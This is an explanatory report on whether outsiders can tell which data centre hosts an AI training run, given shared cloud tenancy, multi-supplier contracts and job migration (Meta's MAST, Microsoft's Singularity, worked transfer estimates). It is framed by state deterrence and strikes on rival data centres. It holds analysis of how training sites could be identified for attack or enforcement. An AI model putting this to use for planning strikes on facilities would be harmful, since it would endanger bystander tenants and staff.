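# Targeting AI training compute when cloud workloads are shared and mobile

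## Training runs, data centres and the question of where the work is done

AI training compute is the specialised chips, and the time on those chips, that developers use to produce AI models. States, strategists and treaty designers have discussed damaging or threatening the data centres where a rival trains its models, usually to slow the rival down but sometimes to enforce an agreement. Most versions of this idea depend on an outsider being able to tell which data centre is doing the training, which may be difficult because cloud companies run many customers' work in one building and move work between buildings. Some also now spread a single training job over several sites.

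### Chips, buildings and regions

The basic unit of AI compute is the accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of training and using AI models. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), a kind of chip originally made for video games. Google makes its own accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU). A large model needs many accelerators. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, estimates that the first and largest stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of them for weeks or months. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so engineers connect them with a very fast network to form a cluster.

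Clusters are housed in data centres. A data-centre building is called a facility, and several facilities on adjoining land form a campus. Many facilities hold mostly ordinary servers and perhaps a cluster or two. At the other extreme, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale*, a company post of November 2025, each building in Microsoft's newest family of data centres runs a single cluster, on a network that can connect hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

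Cloud providers, which rent out computing over the internet, group their data centres into larger units. Amazon Web Services (AWS) is typical. AWS's *Global infrastructure* defines a region as a physical location with several availability zones, each consisting of one or more data centres. The zones are meant to fail independently. According to AWS's *Availability Zones*, zones in the same region are up to about 100 kilometres apart, far enough that one accident should not disable two of them but close enough to keep copies of data synchronised. Customers renting machines normally choose a region and perhaps a zone. Because a zone can contain several buildings, even a customer's own records may not show which building housed the machines.

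A workload is anything a facility computes, from a website to the training of a model. A customer whose workloads run on a provider's machines is a tenant, usually one of many. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the standard American definition, lists this sharing as an essential feature. The provider pools its machines and reassigns them according to demand, so the customer "generally has no control or knowledge over the exact location" of what it rents, though it may be able to specify a country or a data centre. The definition is general and dates from 2011, and a tenant that rents an entire cluster for half a year is likely to know where the cluster is. But ordinary cloud customers usually don't know where their workloads run, and an outsider starts with even less information.

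### One job, from submission to finished model

Leading developers publish little about how their training jobs proceed hour by hour, so a small, well-documented case is more useful here. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the French company PleIAs and several European universities, describes the making of Baguettotron-600M, a language model with 594 million parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned.

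To start such a job, the developer submits a program and a request for the hardware it needs, in this case 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs, which sat four to a machine. The request goes to a scheduler, the software that decides which machines run each workload and when. PleIAs used Slurm, a scheduler common on research clusters. A request to Slurm typically specifies the number and type of accelerators and leaves the choice of machines to the scheduler, which queues the job until enough machines are free. The developer therefore usually does not decide exactly where the work happens.

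The training run comes next. It is the computation that produces one model's parameters, and it repeats one step many times. In each step of the Baguettotron run, the 16 GPUs took in 512 passages of text, 32 each, or about 1.05 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each GPU calculated how badly the model predicted the passages it had received and what change to the parameters would improve the predictions. The GPUs then combined their results and updated the model together before any of them went on. Mark Russinovich of Microsoft says in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that one slow part of the process holds up the whole job while the other GPUs sit idle. Developers have therefore preferred to keep a run inside one building.

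The run took 151,000 steps and about 52.6 hours, spread over two Slurm jobs. The second job presumably resumed from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state, where the first had left off. For a larger sibling of the same model, the developers saved a checkpoint every 636 steps in a run of 31,847, or about fifty in all, so a crash would have lost at most about 2% of the work. A second job can run on different machines from the first. The training run therefore remains the same run as its saved state passes from job to job, whichever chips it uses.

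After the last training step, the parameters are the finished model. Running the model to answer requests is called inference, and any suitable machine with a copy of the parameters can do it.

A leading developer's run follows the same sequence with thousands of times as many accelerators, but without the casual queueing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes, in a discussion of how companies track their computing, that *pre-training*, the first stage, requires months of planning and dedicated hardware reservations. The location of the very largest jobs is therefore chosen long in advance, and a fair number of people know where it is.

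### From one long job to several kinds of work

Until a few years ago, training a language model could be described as one long job with some light polishing at the end. According to Microsoft, training has since "evolved from a single monolithic job into a range of workloads with different requirements". Microsoft has an interest in saying this because it sells infrastructure that can switch between those workloads, but the research literature supports the claim.

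In pre-training, which comes first, the model processes enormous quantities of text, images or other data and learns general patterns in them. The Baguettotron run was pre-training. Fine-tuning then trains the resulting model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Both apply the step described above to data that exists before the run begins.

Reinforcement learning is different, because the model produces its own training data as it goes. The developer gives it a batch of problems. The model attempts each problem several times, a checking program or a second model scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the parameters so that attempts of the successful kind become more likely. Then the adjusted model gets the next batch. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language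 Models*, a survey of 86 works, divide the time of one such round into four parts:

T = T_roll + T_rew + T_upd + T_sync

T_roll is the time taken to generate the attempts, a step engineers call the rollout. T_rew is the time taken to score them, T_upd is the time taken to update the parameters, and T_sync is the time taken to send the new parameters back to the machines that generate the attempts. With B problems and G attempts at each, a round needs B × G complete answers before the update can start, at least in the simplest arrangement, where the steps run one after another.

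Only T_upd is training in the older sense. The rollout is inference, in which the model reads a prompt and writes an answer one token at a time, often using the same software that companies use to serve their customers. Gholipour and colleagues found that rollouts took 49% of the average round's time on one workload and 58% on a version with longer chains of reasoning. They cite earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and, where answers are very long, over 90%. *TAILROLL* (2026), which proposes a faster way to schedule rollouts, reports 50–76% across its own workloads. These figures come from researchers working to make rollouts more efficient, who have some reason to pick cases where rollouts take a long time. Even at the low end, about half the time in this kind of training goes to work that uses the chips in much the same way as answering users.

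The two halves, generation and updating, can also use physically separate machines, so a single training run may have two locations. According to *ReFlow* (2026), generation needs machines that produce answers in bulk, while the update needs intensive computation with heavy communication between GPUs. *RolloutPipe* (2026) reports that many newer systems therefore run the two on independent pools of GPUs.

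Generating answers for training resembles ordinary inference, but Gholipour and colleagues list five differences. The trainer has all its problems at the start of a round and can arrange them freely, whereas a public service has to take requests as they come. An update can't be completed until the last answer it needs arrives, so one slow answer can delay everything. The same problems return in later rounds, which makes the length of their answers partly predictable. The model's parameters change after every update. And the answers have to agree numerically with the trainer's calculations, which use them as input. Whoever operates the software can easily see all five differences. But they concern how the work is organised, and a GPU generating an answer for a trainer does nearly the same arithmetic as one generating an answer for a customer.

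In synthetic-data generation, a developer uses existing models to write text on which a new model will train. Nothing about the machines marks this work as training, because no parameters change while they do it. *It's All Training* gives an unusually complete account of the compute involved. PleIAs used 16,044 GPU-hours on its data set and the associated models, including development. Of these, 10,804, or about two thirds, went to generating text by inference, and 4,936 went to training. That ratio should not be applied to a large commercial model, because Baguettotron learned from synthetic text alone and skipped the later stages. The compute used to generate the data is also spread over every further model that trains on it.

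According to the same accounts, the developers trained the helper models that wrote the data using 81,264 calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google runs for paying customers. Some of the computing behind this small French model therefore took place on machines that Google chose, alongside requests from other Gemini users.

### Four meanings of "target"

Targeting AI training can mean targeting any of four things. The first is the building. The second is the accelerators inside it, which are expensive and scarce, and can be moved to another building. The third is a particular training run, which is a computation and, between steps, a saved state. The fourth is the developer's whole project, which includes all the runs, past and planned, and the staff, code, data, money and finished models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* illustrates how much more than one run this includes by dividing a frontier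 company's computing among pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experiments, internal use of the company's own models, and service to outside customers.

An example with invented numbers shows how the permanent loss of a data centre can delay a training project without ending it. A developer plans a 60-day run on 12,000 accelerators in facility A, or 720,000 accelerator-days of work. It also has 8,000 accelerators of the same type in facility B, in another region, where they serve customers and run experiments. On day 40 facility A shuts down for good, with 480,000 accelerator-days complete and 240,000 remaining. A recent checkpoint exists in B's region. The developer suspends that other work, takes two days to set up the run in facility B, and finishes it there in 30 days. The model is ready on day 72, twelve days late. The developer also loses the value of the suspended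 work and may lose some of the accelerators in facility A. That facility's other tenants, who had nothing to do with the model, may have lost more.

The calculation depends on a checkpoint existing somewhere other than A, and on B having accelerators that are free or can be freed, with a network good enough for training. It also assumes that each accelerator works as fast on the run as its counterpart in A did. The months of planning that precede a large pre-training run suggest that a real move would take more than two days. For a small developer with one cluster and no copies elsewhere, all four targets may be nearly the same, and losing a building could end the company. A run can also stop for good with every building intact, for instance if its developer cancels it.

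### Who asks where a run is

Four kinds of actor have reason to ask where computing work is done, and they do not all need the same answer. A state seeking deterrence wants to be able to threaten a rival's AI project so that nobody expects to reach AI dominance undisturbed, which is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed in 2025. Parties enforcing an agreement to limit training must link a particular run to a particular place before they can show that anyone has broken the limit. A belligerent may attack a facility because it supplies services to the enemy, whether or not any model trains there. The strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 made this a practical concern. Political militants generally attack a computer centre because of what it represents or whom it serves, so they may not need to know what is running inside.

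## Shared infrastructure: one building, many users

How much anyone can learn about the work in a facility depends first on how many organisations use it and what they share. This sharing is called multi-tenancy. In cloud computing, the term means that many tenants share a pool of one provider's machines. Property companies use it more loosely, for any building where several firms rent space, even if each keeps its own machines in its own locked room.

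When customers share a pool of machines, the same machine can work for a bank in the morning and a laboratory in the afternoon, and only the provider's records show who used it when. If firms share only the building, though, each room may have the same user for years, even if nobody outside knows who that is.

### Four arrangements

Public cloud regions, such as those of Microsoft's Azure, are the most thoroughly shared arrangement. Microsoft says an ordinary data centre of this kind is "designed to run millions of separate applications for multiple customers", including websites, email and business software. A training run may be going on in the same region, but it is usually a small part of what the region does for its customers. Accelerators are shared less than ordinary servers, though, because a customer training a large model needs a whole cluster to itself for weeks.

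A company can also pool machines among its own teams. Mell and Grance call this a private cloud, even if a third party owns the machines and houses them somewhere else. Meta runs one of the largest private fleets. *Meta’s Hyperscale Infrastructure*, an engineer's overview, describes tens of regions, each with several data centres a few miles apart and up to a million servers. All of Meta's products share one pool. For AI training, each team receives a company-wide quota of GPUs and submits its jobs to a single global queue, and a scheduler picks the region. Meta can do this because it owns all its applications and can move them, whereas a public cloud provider can't move its customers' software so freely.

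In a colocation building, the landlord supplies space, electricity and cooling, and each firm brings its own computers. Equinix, an American company, says it has more than 10,000 customers in over 250 data centres, so the average building houses dozens of firms. AI companies rent on a larger scale and often through more intermediaries. *Anthropic signs $35B cloud deal with Nvidia-backed provider* (De Andres, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report on one such facility. Hut 8 is developing it, the chipmaker Nvidia holds the lease, the cloud provider Lambda will run the computing service, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, will use it. The facility accounts for about 350 megawatts of a campus planned for 1,000 (the industry measures data centres by electrical capacity), which leaves room for other tenants.

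The last arrangement is a campus leased whole to one AI developer. Anthropic began moving towards it in 2026 with a programme called Anthropic Direct. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes the programme using the prospectus for Anthropic's planned IPO. Anthropic leases the chips itself and places them in dedicated facilities that other companies operate for it. The first of these facilities opened in 2026. Anthropic expects the programme to take a growing share of its compute spending, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* reports that Anthropic is in talks to lease another gigawatt directly, so as to rely less on cloud providers.

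Sharing conceals the least when one developer leases a whole campus. All the AI work on the site is that developer's, so anyone who learns the tenant's name knows whose models the machines train or run. The name is hard to keep secret, since a lease of this size has to appear in some company's accounts. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, traced several of Anthropic's arrangements through the other parties' filings, including a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts recorded by the data-centre company TeraWulf. If the largest developers keep moving into buildings they don't share, the argument that clouds conceal training will apply to less and less of the training that governments worry about most. It will still apply to smaller developers, and to whatever the large ones continue to rent from clouds.

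### Who rents from whom

Even a developer with its own campus does some of its work elsewhere. One developer can have many suppliers at once, as the contracts in Anthropic's prospectus show. The figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

| Supplier | Accelerators | Amount | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs, leased as equipment | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, the first capacity in 2026 |
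| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 |
| Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | Several kinds, including Amazon's own Trainium | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 |
| Nscale | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 |
| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 |
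| AMD | AMD GPUs | Probably over $20 billion | First capacity in 2027 |

The amounts are commitments, not money already spent. Some are minimums and others are ceilings, and much of the capacity does not exist yet. Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from about $540 billion to about $800 billion. Global Data Center Hub points out that the prospectus leaves its total blank and that its separate measures overlap. But nobody disputes the number of suppliers, and each supplier may use several sites.

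OpenAI also buys from competing cloud providers. In October 2025 Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to buy a further $250 billion of its cloud services. Within a week Amazon announced a seven-year, $38 billion contract with OpenAI. Amazon and Microsoft each supply both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google supplies Anthropic while training its own Gemini models. A single developer may therefore rent from several providers that each serve other developers too.

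Contracts between companies don't prove that rival developers share a site, because a provider could put each of them in a separate place. SpaceX's prospectus provides more direct evidence. The company, whose AI division makes the Grok models, has two large computing sites, Colossus and Colossus II. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), it told investors that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II and that Anthropic was renting capacity across both sites for $1.25 billion a month. Two competing developers therefore had rights to capacity at Colossus II in the same month, though the passage doesn't establish whether they shared a building or a cluster. The evidence from Microsoft's Fairwater sites is less direct, because it concerns the dedicated network that links them rather than a single site. Microsoft says this network supports OpenAI, Microsoft's own AI research team and its Copilot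 assistant, among other work.

The pairings of users and sites also change. Either side can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice once their initial periods run out, in January and March 2027. Anthropic also rents capacity for short periods when demand exceeds what its long contracts provide, and *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts that spending at $5.0 billion for a single quarter. An accurate list of who uses which site may therefore be wrong within months.

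### Who knows what

Identifying which facility is doing the training involves several questions, and different people hold the answers. The table shows what each party can normally learn. It generalises from the four arrangements, and particular contracts will differ.

| | Who owns the building? | Who rents it? | What class of work runs there? | Which run is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Yes for a leased site; often not in a public cloud | Knows its own contract, rarely its neighbours' | Yes, for its own work | Yes, for its own work |
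| Provider's scheduler (its records) | No; the provider keeps this elsewhere | Customer accounts, but not always the final user | Number of machines and length of job; purpose only sometimes | A job number, seldom the name of a model |
| Site staff | Usually | Usually in a colocation building or a whole-campus lease; seldom in a public cloud | The type of equipment, and some idea of its use | Not unless someone tells them |
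| Home government with legal powers | Yes, from registers | Yes, if it demands the contracts | Yes, if it demands records from the provider or tenant | Yes, if the tenant is within its jurisdiction and has kept records |
| Outside observer | Often, from public records | Sometimes, from filings and the press | By inference, with varying confidence | Rarely, unless the developer announces it |

The answers get harder to find from left to right because they are kept in different kinds of records. Registers and company accounts show ownership. Contracts show tenancy, but the parties may keep them confidential for a time. The provider's operating data shows the class of work, at least roughly. The identity of a run is found mainly in the developer's own software and its staff's memory.

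Knowing who owns or leases a building can also mislead an observer about who uses it. When Hut 8 announced its lease in July 2026, it described the tenant only as an investment-grade customer (one with a good credit rating). Nvidia's name came out later, and the press reported Anthropic's part at the start of September. Someone who traced only the lease would have concluded that Nvidia, a chipmaker, was the user. The chips can also have a different owner. Cape Fear Advisors describe a company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, with about $35 billion of debt and details spread across four other companies' filings.

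The tenant at Nscale's newest campus changed before the campus opened. ITPro's *Reports: Anthropic signs $45bn cloud computing deal with Nscale* reports that Nscale named Microsoft as the first customer in March 2026, for 1.35 gigawatts. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Ramps Up Infrastructure Spending Ahead Of IPO, Says Report*, which relies on Bloomberg, Microsoft had signed only a letter of intent and withdrew in the summer. Anthropic then took about 460 megawatts in the first of three planned buildings. An analyst who relied on the March announcement would have identified the wrong company and overestimated its capacity almost threefold.

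A cloud provider may also see only part of a customer's computing. It can see how much the customer uses its service, and Anthropic warns investors that its cloud suppliers, who are also its competitors, may "gain insight" into its business and its need for compute. But Anthropic divides work among its suppliers' chips with its own software, which Forlini reports it spent years building to keep costs down and avoid depending on any one supplier. Google, Amazon and Microsoft presumably each have records only of what Anthropic runs on their own machines. If so, a government that wanted a complete picture would do better to ask Anthropic than any cloud company.

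Legal powers make the biggest difference in the table. A government can order a company in its jurisdiction to produce contracts, logs and witnesses. It still has to know whom to ask, and the records may be incomplete or hard to interpret, but it doesn't have to infer the workload from the building's appearance. A rival state has no such power over a foreign developer, so it starts from the bottom row unless it has spies or sources inside the companies.

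The SpaceX prospectus is one notable exception to that row. It publicly named a model in training and the site where it was being trained, which answers the hardest of the four questions. SpaceX wanted investors to see that the machines had a use. Developers who want to raise money or advertise their progress will sometimes disclose what no outsider could have worked out. But they choose when to disclose it, and the information can be out of date by the time anyone acts on it.

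### Is there such a thing as a training data centre?

An AI developer could use the same data centre campus for training at some hours and for serving customers at others. This could happen even at a campus built for that developer alone, which is the best candidate for the label "training data centre" because it has no other tenants. People who discuss attacks on AI training, or treaties to limit it, often use that label as though it described a type of building, like a steelworks.

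An operator has good reason to move accelerators from serving to training when demand falls, because they cost about as much to own when idle as when busy, and people send fewer requests at night. Meta already does something similar with ordinary servers. *Meta's Hyperscale Infrastructure* describes how they are reassigned to other services when few people are using the site. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", but it does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. Microsoft promises that Fairwater can switch between training and inference.

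An example with invented numbers shows what this does to the label. A campus has 100,000 accelerators. For 16 hours a day, 70,000 of them answer users' requests and 30,000 train models. For the other 8 hours, 20,000 answer requests and 80,000 train. Training then takes

30,000 × 16 + 80,000 × 8 = 1,120,000 accelerator-hours

out of a daily total of 2,400,000, or about 47%. At three in the morning four fifths of the campus is training, and at noon less than a third of it is. Over the whole day the campus mostly serves users. If the developer moves 10,000 accelerators from serving to training during the 16 busy hours, the share rises to 53% and the campus mostly trains, with no change to the building, the chips or the tenant.

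Even the 47% depends on what counts as training. If all of it were reinforcement learning and rollouts took half the machine time, only about 23% of the campus's accelerator-hours would go to updating a model's parameters. The rest would be inference, including the rollouts.

Company-wide figures don't show how a particular site is used. Tom's Hardware estimates from the prospectus that in the first half of 2026 at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude, and at most 27% to serving paying customers. This is good evidence that serving customers took the smaller part of Anthropic's compute. But the 66% includes a good deal of inference, because Anthropic's staff use Claude in their work. It is also an average over all the company's suppliers, so a particular site could be devoted almost entirely to customers or not serve them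 at all.

The example exaggerates how freely the largest jobs can expand and contract. Running a big pre-training job only in the quiet hours would waste the hardware reserved for it. Smaller experiments and rollouts fit a daily rhythm much better. When a developer commits a whole campus to one pre-training run, "training data centre" is an accurate description for as long as the run lasts. After that, the developer may use the same accelerators to serve the finished model, so anyone who applies the label to a building should give the dates it covers.

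## Load balancing and migration: how work moves between facilities

The work at a campus can change because the operator gives the same accelerators a different job or because the work moves to another facility. Cloud companies move computing between facilities, and this is one of the main reasons for doubting that an outsider could locate a training run. But "moving workloads" can mean at least four processes, and only one of them transfers a partly finished computation from one place to another.

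### Four processes

Load balancing spreads users' requests over machines that are ready to answer them. *Meta’s Hyperscale Infrastructure* describes how this works for a request to Facebook. The request first reaches a small data centre near the user, which passes it to one of Meta's main regions. A planning tool periodically recalculates how much traffic each region should take, based on its capacity and the network delay. Inside the region, a load balancer divides the requests among tens of thousands of servers. Placement software also chooses where to keep copies of Meta's finished AI models, so inference can follow the traffic without moving partly completed work. If a machine fails, the software can retry the request on another one, as Meta (2025) notes in a history of its infrastructure.

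Initial placement is the choice of where a new job will run. In a public cloud, the customer normally chooses at least the region, although Microsoft has previewed a service that sets up machines in several regions at once. Once placed, the job may stay where it is until it ends.

Preemption means stopping a less important job so that a more important one can use its machines. The stopped job waits and may well resume on the same machines a few hours later.

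Migration means stopping a workload in one place and resuming it in another. A preempted job migrates if the scheduler finds machines for it elsewhere before its old ones become free.

Load balancing has very little bearing on where a training run is, though it is probably what most people have in mind when they say that work in the cloud has no fixed location. The other three processes matter more, and two large companies have described how they handle them.

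### How Meta places its training jobs

*MAST* (Choudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the scheduler that runs Meta's global queue for AI training. Before Meta built it, each team chose a region, then stored its training data and started its jobs there. Across tens of regions and tens of thousands of GPUs, these separate choices overloaded some regions. In the most overloaded region, demand for GPU time from high-priority jobs alone was 2.63 times the supply.

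Meta decides where to store training data before anyone submits a job. Each training job must read all its data from within its own region, because reading from a distant one would leave expensive GPUs idle. A program called Tetris calculates each day which region should hold each table of data. It uses records of recurring jobs, such as models that Meta retrains daily, to try to balance GPU demand across regions while limiting traffic between them. The calculation takes about five hours, and copying the data can take much longer. Tetris also puts extra copies of popular tables in other regions so that more than one region can run the jobs that need them. These copies increase storage use by roughly 75% to 125%, which Meta considers worthwhile to keep its GPUs busy.

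The global scheduler ranks the jobs waiting in the queue by priority. If two have the same priority, the one with more credit goes first:

credit = a × min(waiting time, cap) + b × (1 − team's recent use ÷ all teams' recent use)

Meta can adjust the weights a and b. A job gains credit by waiting, up to a limit, and by belonging to a team that has used little lately. Teams that exceed their quota can still submit jobs, but those jobs drop to the lowest priority.

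The regional schedulers then compete for the job at the top of the queue. Each one checks whether its region has the data and the right hardware, and drops out if it doesn't. The remaining schedulers each draw up a plan and score it. A plan that uses spare machines scores higher than one that stops other jobs. If every plan has to stop jobs, plans score higher for stopping fewer jobs, and for choosing ones that have low priority and have already run for a long time. The region with the best score gets the job.

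A cluster manager called Twine carries out the winning plan. It saves a checkpoint of any job it has to stop, then starts the new job on the freed machines. Setting up the machines takes about two and a half minutes for the median job and can take ten minutes or more for a very large language model. The stopped job waits for the scheduler to place it again. Because the queue is global, the job can presumably resume in a different region if that region has its data. Where a job runs therefore depends on what other teams at Meta are running, and the engineer who submits it can't know the location in advance.

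The demand-to-supply ratio in the worst region fell from 2.63 to 0.98, which Choudhury and colleagues attribute to the version of data placement that Meta introduced in 2022. Jobs came to occupy 98% of available GPU time, and usually fewer than one job in a thousand had to wait for data to arrive.

According to the same paper, MAST handles tens of thousands of jobs a day, and the average job is preempted once. Over 30 days, about 30% of workloads ran in more than one region. That share includes workloads that ran in different regions on different days, so a model that Meta retrained in one region on Monday and in another on Tuesday would be counted, even if neither run moved partway through.

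Most of the jobs are also small. The median GPU job uses 16 GPUs, and 99% use no more than 128. Half of them run for 20 minutes or less before they finish or lose their machines, though the highest-priority jobs may never lose their machines. Pre-training Meta's large language models, by contrast, used tens of thousands of GPUs at a time, when the largest regional pool under MAST held about 20,000. Those two numbers are hard to reconcile exactly, but few other regions, if any, could have taken such a job.

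Many of a large company's training jobs therefore move between facilities, but the runs that governments worry about may hardly move. Meta's *Training large language models at scale* (2024) describes a shift from many modest training jobs to "fewer jobs, but incredibly large ones", which makes job counts a less informative measure of movement each year.

### Microsoft's Singularity

Microsoft tried to make migration routine. *Singularity* (Shukla, Sivathanu and colleagues, 2022) describes a scheduler for the company's worldwide stock of accelerators that can preempt, migrate and resize every job by default, without the customer changing any code. The aim was to leave no accelerator idle. If one region had spare chips, a job from elsewhere could use them until a higher-priority job needed them.

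A training program is hard to move because it normally sends its commands straight to particular GPUs and keeps track of where everything sits in their memory. Singularity puts another program, the device proxy, between the training program and the GPUs. The proxy passes each command to whichever GPU the scheduler has assigned. In the large-model tests, this extra layer did not slow training down.

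To move a job, the scheduler first waits until no GPUs are exchanging results. For the largest models, this is the end of a training step, usually a few seconds away. The system then saves the GPUs' memory and the program's state, uploads both to storage, downloads them at the destination and restarts the job at the exact instruction where it stopped. A job restarted from an ordinary checkpoint has to repeat whatever it did after the last save.

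Resizing works by making several of a job's workers take turns on one GPU. A job written for 32 workers still has 32 when it runs on 16 GPUs, but each step takes about twice as long. This requires the workers sharing a GPU to hold copies of the same part of the model, so a job can't shrink below the number of GPUs that one full copy of the model needs.

Shukla and colleagues timed these migrations on seven models, six of which appear below. "Transfer" is the part of the migration time spent uploading and downloading.

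| Model | Parameters | GPUs | Migration to as many GPUs | Of which transfer | Move to half as many GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet169 | 14 million | 16 | 64 s | 40 s | 69 s |
| PyramidNet | 24 million | 16 | 28 s | 7 s | 31 s |
| BERT | 109 million | 16 | 36 s | 17 s | 45 s |
| InternalQ | 355 million | 16 | 46 s | 24 s | 68 s |
| GPT-2 | 1.8 billion | 32 | 72 s | 44 s | 122 s |
| InternalT | 8 billion | 32 | 141 s | 98 s | 228 s |

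The smallest model was one of the slower ones to move, probably because the system also had to save several gigabytes of ordinary program memory. For the two largest models, the transfer took most of the time, and transfer time grows with model size. A pause of two or three minutes is still trivial for a job that runs for days.

Microsoft's tests used at most 32 GPUs and models of up to 8 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of a trillion-parameter model. The design allows moves between regions, but the paper does not say that any of the timed moves crossed a regional boundary. The table therefore does not show that Microsoft could move a frontier training run to another region in two minutes. Under the service levels that Microsoft outlined for customers, as under Meta's priorities, the scheduler is least likely to disturb the jobs that developers care about most. Premium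 jobs were to lose their machines "almost never", and the cheapest jobs frequently.

### What came after

Microsoft seems to have continued the work under the name Project Forge. Microsoft Mechanics (2023), the company's video series, demonstrated Forge's checkpointing. Bisson (2024) describes a later version, based on a talk by Russinovich, an author of the Singularity paper. Forge treats all the AI accelerators in Azure as "One Pool". A high-priority workload can evict a lower-priority one, which then moves to a different class of accelerator or to another region. That goes beyond Singularity, which resized jobs on accelerators of a single type. But Bisson is summarising a presentation and gives no timings, so this account is stronger evidence of what Microsoft designed Forge to do than of how often it moves large jobs this way.

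Meta said in 2025 that it was extending MAST and Twine to support training across data centres that are far apart, which differs from moving a run between them. Inference is also becoming harder to move. The programme for @Scale's *Systems & Reliability 2025* (2025), a Meta engineering conference, lists a talk on workloads that are too large for a single server. Serving such a model requires several machines to start together, much as training does.

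Academic and industrial researchers have worked on making training jobs more flexible. *TrainMover* (2024) replaces machines in a running job. It prepares the new machine while the job continues, then switches over at the end of a training step, and its designers claim a tenth of the usual downtime. This helps a job survive a faulty machine, but the job as a whole stays where it is. *Sailor* (2025) plans training on clusters that change in size, mix several kinds of GPU or span several regions, and its designers evaluated it on models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026) proposes a scheduler that favors regions with cheap electricity. Its evaluation simulated six regions and models of 14 to 101 billion parameters. Engineers clearly want training to be more mobile than it is, but simulations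 and tests on small models reveal little about whether anyone has moved a frontier run.

### What a job needs at the other end

A training job can resume somewhere else only if the new place can take it, and large jobs are demanding guests.

All the tasks of a training job have to start together, which engineers call gang scheduling. A web service that needs 10,000 machines can start with 9,000 and run a little slower, but a training job normally waits until all 10,000 are available. When Meta published its account of its MAST scheduler, MAST also couldn't split one job's tasks between clusters, even within a region.

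Under MAST, every training job must have its data nearby, but Meta lets its ordinary analytics jobs read some of their data from another region.

The accelerators at the two facilities have to match, or nearly match. Meta says it deploys five or six types of hardware a year and that the mixture makes workloads difficult to move. Conference slides from Meta (2025) list performance, reliability and numerics as concerns when training on mixed hardware. Numerics are a concern because different chips can round the same calculation differently, and small differences may build up over a long run. Software can hide some of these hardware differences, and Microsoft's One Pool suggests it can hide quite a lot of them for some jobs.

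A job can only run where the network is fast enough. At Meta, bandwidth between regions was about a tenth of that between data centres in the same region, and Choudhury and colleagues say that splitting a job across regions would make performance unacceptable. Clusters with the same chips can also have different networks. According to Bisson, the supercomputers that Microsoft builds for OpenAI have a single high-speed network covering tens of thousands of servers, whereas those for other customers connect 10,000 to 20,000 GPUs. A run designed for an OpenAI supercomputer might not fit on one built for another customer.

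### Moving a trillion-parameter run

A worked example shows which of these requirements matters most. The numbers are illustrative unless a source is named. A developer is halfway through training a one-trillion-parameter model and wants to move the run to another region over a 100-gigabit-per-second link.

The state of the run takes up about 14 bytes per parameter. Two of these hold the working copy of the parameter, four hold a more precise copy, and eight hold two running averages that the training method uses to decide the next adjustment. So the state comes to

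10¹² × 14 bytes = 14 TB, or 112 × 10¹² bits

and the transfer takes

112 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes.

Shukla and colleagues' measurements suggest that 14 bytes per parameter is reasonable but perhaps low. An ordinary checkpoint was 24.2 GB for their 1.8-billion-parameter model, or about 13 bytes per parameter, and 274 GB for their 8-billion-parameter model, or about 34 bytes per parameter. At 34 bytes per parameter, the transfer would take about 45 minutes.

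The training data takes longer to transfer. A petabyte is 8 × 10¹⁵ bits and needs 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours, on the same link. A model trained on text probably needs less data than that. According to Meta's slides, Llama 4 was trained on 30 trillion tokens, which at four bytes each would be 120 TB and take under three hours. Images and video take up far more space. A developer who expects to move can copy the data beforehand, as Tetris does, and then transfer only the state at the time of the move.

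Real transfers can be much slower or much faster than this. The median copy that Tetris makes is only 565 MB. The link in the example would carry that in about a twentieth of a second, yet the median transfer takes 2.1 hours. Such copying runs in the background and has to give way to more urgent traffic. But Tetris moves hundreds of petabytes between regions every day. Even 100 petabytes a day averages about 9,000 gigabits per second, or about ninety times the capacity of the example's link. A company with such a network could move 14 TB quickly.

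The developer then needs somewhere to put the run. Suppose the run uses 16,000 accelerators, and the developer has three other regions with 20,000 accelerators of the right type in each. In every region, 400 are idle, 12,600 are doing low-priority work, and 7,000 are serving customers or doing something else that the developer won't interrupt. Stopping all the low-priority work in one region would leave 13,000 accelerators available, which is too few to start the run. The three regions together could provide 39,000, but this only helps if the developer can spread a single run over several facilities at once. With resizing of the kind that Singularity offers, the run's 16,000 workers could share 8,000 accelerators in one region and train at half speed. Otherwise, the run's state would arrive in 19 minutes, but training couldn't resume until enough accelerators were free.

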